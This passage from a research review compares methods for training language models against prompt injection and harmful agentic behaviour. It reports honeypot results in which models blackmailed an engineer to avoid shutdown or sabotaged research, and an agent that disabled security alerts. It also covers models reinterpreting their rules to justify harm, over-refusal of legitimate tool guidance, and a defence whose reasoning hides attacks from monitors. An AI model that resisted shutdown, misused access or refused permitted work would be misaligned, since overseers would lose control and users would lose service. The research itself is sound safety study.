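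| Comparison | Number of examples | Variety of strategies | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer and PISmith | Different | Estimated by a model | Not controlled |
| PIPETTE-Red and the other two | Different | Estimated by a model | Not controlled |
| CHASE and PAIR | Unknown for PAIR | Not measured | Not controlled |
| Hardest and random halves | Equal | Not measured | Changed deliberately |

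Gupta and colleagues come closest to isolating one factor, but their hardest prompts may also use a different mix of strategies from the others. In the comparison of RL-Hammer and PISmith, more examples did not reliably help. Variety is a plausible explanation, but difficulty could also be responsible. PISmith might, for example, have collected thousands of injections that the model could easily learn to resist.

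A cleaner experiment would start with a large pool of attacks that people had labelled by strategy. Researchers could draw sets of 1,000 and 4,000 attacks from it, using two, four or eight strategies per set, with every set breaking the original model equally often. They would train a copy of the model on each set, then test all the copies on strategies absent from every set and on harmless requests that resemble attacks. If 1,000 attacks with eight strategies protected the model better than 4,000 with two, without causing more needless refusals, developers would have good reason to look for new strategies instead of more examples of old ones.

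## Teaching the reason for a correction and the step that went wrong

A developer can also try to teach the model more from each failure by changing what the training signal contains. Most methods so far give the model a correct response to copy or a score for its own response. A correction can also include the reason an action was wrong, or mark the step where a response went wrong. Either addition could help the model choose among the many rules that fit the same correction.

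### Anthropic's experiments with staged dilemmas

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from across the industry sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how the company tried to train this behaviour out of its own models. The researchers measured it with honeypots, staged situations in which a model has a goal and comes across an unethical way to achieve it. In one, an assistant that handles a company's email learns that a manager is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Two others give the model a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful action in an average of 22% of cases across the three.

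The team first tried training on similar dilemmas. Claude wrote tens of thousands of them, and a filter removed every response that took the harmful action. Training on about 10,000 of the remaining responses, or 30 million tokens, reduced the rate only to 15%.

The team then added a paragraph to the model's instructions and collected new responses. The most effective version described an assistant that is open about its uncertainty, opposes deception and leaves final decisions to people. The team deleted this paragraph before training, so the model learned to respond that way without it. The filter again kept only responses that avoided the harmful action, but these responses discussed the model's ethics and values more. Training on them cut the rate to about 3%, or to about 1% with 85 million tokens of such data.

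Just 3 million tokens of a very different dataset did as well. In these conversations, the user faces the dilemma and the model gives advice. For example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be able to act more widely without human approval. Claude declines to pick a threshold, explains why that decision belongs to the people responsible for the grid, and suggests ways to speed up approval.

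| Training data | Tokens | Harmful actions in the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas with good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Dilemmas with good actions and ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Ethical advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice lowered the rate by about 7 percentage points per million tokens, while the largest set of dilemmas lowered it by about 0.25 points. The advice looks even more efficient if we count failures instead of tokens, because none of its conversations is a counterexample and one known type of failure was enough to produce the whole dataset. The team gave Claude a short description of the fault, which was a willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests, and asked it for related principles and situations.

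The responses needed editing, though. Claude drafted each one with part of its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave, in its instructions. Another instance of Claude then compared the conversation with the relevant section and rewrote the response to fit it better. Without this rewriting step, the rate was 19%, barely below the original model's. Leaving out a separate step that improved the users' questions made almost no difference.

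Kutasov and colleagues also tested the trained models with an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour. The model trained on advice scored best overall, ahead of the models trained on the smaller and larger sets of dilemmas. Released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on artificial honeypots and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

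The team therefore warns that training on situations like those in a test can hide a fault, because the score improves while the broader problem remains, and the developer loses a way of detecting it. They still consider such training sensible for a narrow problem, such as susceptibility to a particular jailbreak.

### Falling back on pretraining

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the models' misbehaviour: the safety training had encouraged it by accident, training for other abilities had caused it, or the safety training had left a gap. They now think the gap is largely responsible. The safety training for Claude 4 consisted almost entirely of chats in which the model had no tools, so it contained few examples of an agent acting by itself. They think the model treated the honeypot as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as an AI in such a story might.

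Several results support this. In one honeypot, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the prompt gave the AI a different name, which suggests the safety training applied mainly to the character called Claude. Training on 14 million tokens of fictional stories about well-behaved AIs reduced harmful actions, although the stories weren't written to resemble the honeypots. With a larger collection of stories and documents about the constitution, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Later reinforcement learning reduced misbehaviour further, which is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning caused it.

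This evidence is more direct than the earlier experiments on refusals, which concerned only the later parts of a response, but it isn't conclusive. The stories might have taught better behaviour directly instead of changing what the model falls back on, and the team isn't sure which features of the stories matter. The rate was also fairly high under the name Claude, so a change of character explains only part of the problem.

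### How much the reasons contributed

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrations alone. Their better-controlled evidence comes from comparing the two sets of dilemmas. Both sets used the same kind of prompt, every response avoided the harmful action, and the results were similar when the team cut each dataset to 8,000 transcripts. So neither the subject nor the number of examples can explain the difference between 15% and 3%.

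However, the extra instructions changed the model's conduct as well as its explanations. In one published example, a model with these instructions also records the problem openly and looks for a proper channel for its objection. A model without them rejects sabotage and also gives a reason, briefly mentioning its integrity. The 3% could come from fuller reasons, better conduct or both.

The comparison between dilemmas and advice is much less controlled. The two differ in subject, in who faces the choice, and in how Claude wrote and edited the responses. The model that wrote the responses may also differ, since the team used the best Claude model available for each step of the advice pipeline. The 28-fold saving in tokens therefore can't be credited to reasons alone.

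The rewriting experiment removes some of these differences by keeping the subject and the users' questions the same. It shows that the subject of the advice had very little effect by itself. But the rewriting could have improved the recommendations as well as the explanations. The unedited drafts came from a model instructed to follow the constitution, so asking for principled responses isn't always enough.

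A more direct test would be to keep every recommendation in the finished advice but replace the explanations with practical detail of the same length. If a model trained on that version did much worse in the honeypots, the missing explanations would be the likely cause.

### Identical demonstrations and different values

In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment in which the demonstrations were identical and only the stated values differed. A model spec is a document describing how a developer wants a model to behave. Their method, MSM, adds a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the model trains on generated documents that discuss the spec.

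Researchers wrote two specs for the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One spec explained the preferences as valuing affordability, and the other as a liking for American things. They trained two copies of Llama-3.1 8B, each on documents about a different spec, then trained both on the same conversations about cheese. The copy trained on the affordability spec then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The other copy took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

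In the halving algorithm's terms, the cheese conversations left both rules as candidates, and the documents determined which one the model adopted. Training on the documents without the conversations had a weaker effect, so the conversations contributed too.

Li and colleagues then tried the method on dilemmas like Anthropic's, in which a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced. The spec explained why fear of being shut down can distort a model's judgement, and why a model should distrust the idea that the ends justify the means. The demonstrations were simple conversations with one question and one answer. The table gives the share of cases in which each model took a harmful action:

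| Training | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations that include written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer demonstrations to reach the same result. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer, or 10 times fewer if the demonstrations included reasoning. These are large gains per demonstration, but the documents came to 41 million tokens. They also discussed self-preservation, the motive the test was designed to provoke. Qwen3 also got close to zero without any documents when it had enough demonstrations that included reasoning.

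### Reasoning about written rules

The middle row of the table is based on the first stage of deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024. A developer gives a model a written policy and a request, and the model reasons about which rules apply before it answers. The developer then removes the policy from the prompt and trains the model on the reasoning and the answer, so it learns to recall the rules by itself. The full method adds reinforcement learning with a judge that can read the policy.

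He and colleagues cite the 2024 work as evidence that this kind of reasoning helps a model resist unseen jailbreaks. In PIPETTE, they adapted it to prompt injection, where the two reasoning checks added little robustness but helped the agent finish more of its tasks under attack. OpenAI had used a similar approach in 2025 to reduce covert actions by its o3 model, though some of the improvement may come from o3 recognising when it is being tested.

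A model can also learn to quote rules without applying them properly. Li and colleagues found that some models reinterpreted their own safety policies to justify a harmful action. To see what would prevent this, they compared three specs with the same five rules. One contained only the rules, another added the reasons for each rule, and the third added more detailed subrules that were as long as the reasons. The number of tokens in the documents and in the demonstrations was the same for all three specs.

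Both additions reduced harmful actions. On Qwen2.5, misuse of the policies fell from 20% to 2% with the reasons and to 12% with the subrules. On Qwen3, it fell from 6% to 0% with the reasons and to 2% with the subrules. This is the best evidence that reasons do more than add text, at least in how a model interprets its rules. The subrules also helped, so some of the benefit of an explanation may come from making the desired behaviour more specific.

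### A mark for every token

An explanation of values doesn't tell a model which of its 10,000 tokens caused a failure, and neither does an outcome reward. Token-level self-distillation tries to provide this information. In ordinary distillation, one model learns to imitate a stronger one. In self-distillation, the stronger model is a copy of the same model with additional information in its prompt. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use it to learn from feedback such as error messages:

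1. The model attempts a task, for example by writing a program.
2. The program runs, and the environment returns feedback, such as the line on which it crashed.
3. The same model receives the task and the feedback. It doesn't write a new answer, but calculates how likely it would now be to write each token of its first attempt.
4. Tokens that have become less likely get a negative mark, and tokens that have become more likely get a positive one. The update changes the model's probabilities accordingly.

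The mark for token $y_t$ is

$$A_t=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,f,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

where $x$ is the task, $f$ is the feedback, $y_{<t}$ is the part of the attempt before that token, and $\pi_\theta$ gives the model's probabilities. The full method also marks other tokens that the model could have written at each point.

Suppose a user asks for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to $n$, the model writes one that includes $n$, and the user replies "Don't include n." The model originally gave the faulty part of the code a probability of 90%, but gives it 10% when the feedback is in its context. That part's mark is $\log(0.1/0.9)$, or about −2.2. The function's first line is as likely as before, so its mark is zero. An outcome reward would have made that correct line less likely along with the mistake.

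On a set of 131 programming problems, Qwen3 8B reached 48.8% accuracy with this method and 41.2% with the outcome-based method GRPO. The method matched GRPO's final accuracy after a quarter as many attempts. When Hübotter and colleagues averaged the marks into a single score for each attempt, training still worked better than GRPO, so the feedback helped even when it didn't show where the mistake was. Giving each token its own mark helped further.

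The kind of feedback also made a difference:

| Information in the prompt when the model marks its attempt | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Error messages and failed tests | 39.9% |
| A correct solution from another of its attempts | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, and a copy of the original attempt | 44.5% |

Larger models gained more from self-distillation, and a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters did worse with it than with GRPO. A weak model probably can't use the feedback well enough to mark its own work.

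### Faster learning on familiar problems

These programming results have a serious flaw as evidence of generalisation. The models trained on all 131 problems with half of each problem's tests, and the evaluation used the same problems with the full set of tests. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, repeated the experiment but kept half of the problems out of training. The table shows how many percentage points each model's accuracy changed:

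| Model | Self-distillation, new tests of familiar problems | Self-distillation, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo 3 7B | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

Self-distillation therefore taught the models to solve the training problems, but they got slightly or much worse at new ones. The fourfold saving measures how quickly a model learns problems it will see again. Even on those problems, GRPO overtook self-distillation on both Qwen models after about 160 updates.

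The results on science questions were similar. Self-distillation and GRPO did about equally well on average in the subject used for training. But training on one science subject by self-distillation lowered average accuracy in the other areas by 7 to 17 points, while GRPO raised it slightly.

Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*. They located the errors in wrong answers to logic puzzles and mathematics problems, then gave the marking model the correct solution. Its marks changed barely more at the errors than elsewhere. To find a mistake, the model has to compare the two solutions step by step, and it can't do that when it only calculates probabilities for an existing text.

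The marks became much more useful when a model first wrote a critique that quoted the faulty sentence and explained the error. On the logic puzzles, the marking model then favoured words such as "Wait" or "But" at 23.9% of the positions examined after an error, compared with 7.7% elsewhere. When it had only the correct solution, the figure was 4.9% in both places.

The quote in the critique mainly helped the model react in the right place, and the reason helped it move away from the mistake. On the puzzles, the average push away from the wrong words was 0.62 with both parts, 0.47 with the reason alone and 0.16 with the quote alone, in units of the marks' normal variation within an answer.

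Useful critiques are hard to get. Even when given the correct solution, GPT-5.2 quoted a sentence close to a real error in only 57% to 67% of wrong answers. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did so for only about 20% of its own wrong answers. In a small training run on 320 puzzles, adding critiques gave better results on unfamiliar tasks than either GRPO or self-distillation from correct solutions, but nobody has tested this at scale.

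The review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) concludes that the easiest kind of extra information to obtain is the least useful. It also describes leakage, in which a model learns shortcuts that depend on information it won't have when it is used.

### Removing the injection from the input

A good marking model is easier to build for prompt injection, because the developer plants the injection during training and can therefore also produce a clean version of the same input. A copy of the model that sees only the clean version doesn't have to search for the mistake, because its input contains no injected instruction to follow.

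*SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) uses this for defence. The model being trained answers the attacked input, and a frozen copy of the original model, which sees the clean input instead, marks each token of the answer. Suppose the assistant with the vendor's email drafts a good reply and then forwards the confidential messages. The reply is about equally likely with and without the hidden text, so its marks are close to zero. If forwarding has a probability of 80% with the hidden text and 0.01% without it, its mark is about −9. A single attempt therefore teaches the model to keep writing the reply but stop forwarding the messages.

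They compared this with GRPO and with Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defence that trains on pairs of whole responses, one of which obeys the injection. All three used the same 19,000 examples to train Qwen3.6 27B. The adaptive attacker was PISmith, newly trained against each model and allowed ten attempts per case. The other two columns are for AgentDojo, whose tool-based tasks were unlike anything in the training data:

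| Training | Success of the adaptive attack | Success of a static attack on AgentDojo | AgentDojo tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.9% | 26.7% | 92.8% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 94.0% | 5.5% | 92.8% |
| GRPO | 61.2% | 0.7% | 82.5% |
| SecOPD | 9.0% | 4.7% | 90.7% |

With the same number of examples, SecOPD was far more robust to the adaptive attack than GRPO. GRPO did better against the static attack on AgentDojo, but it also made the agent less useful. Some of that difference comes from GRPO's reward, which measured only whether the model followed the injection, not whether it completed the user's task. Also, only half of GRPO's examples contained injections. The experiment therefore compares two complete training methods and doesn't isolate the effect of marking individual tokens.

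He and colleagues had more success attacking SecOPD, the earlier defence for Qwen3.6 that they compared with PIPETTE. Their genetic search broke it on 30% of tasks. Their weaker adaptive search succeeded on 15%, compared with 40% against the undefended model. Without an attack, SecOPD completed 84.5% of tasks, compared with 93.8% for the original model. PIPETTE uses a variant of self-distillation in which the marking model still sees the injection, along with an instruction to ignore it.

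Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, found that agents trained with earlier defences sometimes stopped during ordinary tasks when a legitimate tool told them what to do next. One agent had permission to change a password and could retrieve the verification code, but it asked the user for the code instead. It had apparently learned to distrust every instruction in a tool's output, which is a form of over-refusal.

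In their remedy, the model first invents tasks that it can complete only by following legitimate guidance from a tool, and writes injections for them. It then learns to give, with or without the injection, the probabilities that the original model gave on the clean task. Unlike SecOPD, which trains on the model's own attempt under attack, this method trains on the original model's successful attempt.

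On AgentDojo, this reduced the success rate of static attacks on a Gemma model from 39.5% to 1.0%, and lowered the share of tasks completed when there was no attack by one point. An earlier method was as robust but lowered that share by seven points. RAISED also kept the model closer to its original behaviour on harmless questions. Supervised fine-tuning on the same attacked tasks changed the model 44 times as much, by a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. Dhouib and colleagues considered only static attacks, so it isn't clear how well the defence would hold up against PISmith. *Erase the Injected Region* (2026) applies the same principle to models that also process images, using a marking model that receives the input with the injected region erased.

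Training a model to act as if there were no injection can make attacks harder to notice. Peng, Lian and colleagues point out that SecOPD's written reasoning doesn't mention the injection, so a monitor that reads the reasoning may get no warning of an attack.

The method also needs a clean version of the input. OpenAI's agent, for example, disabled security alerts after a user told it not to send messages on Slack. There is nothing to remove from that input, because the user's instruction was legitimate and the agent misapplied it. Someone would first have to explain which action was wrong and why the instruction didn't cover it. The critique experiments suggest that a model could then use this explanation to mark its own attempt, but no one seems to have tried this on this kind of failure.
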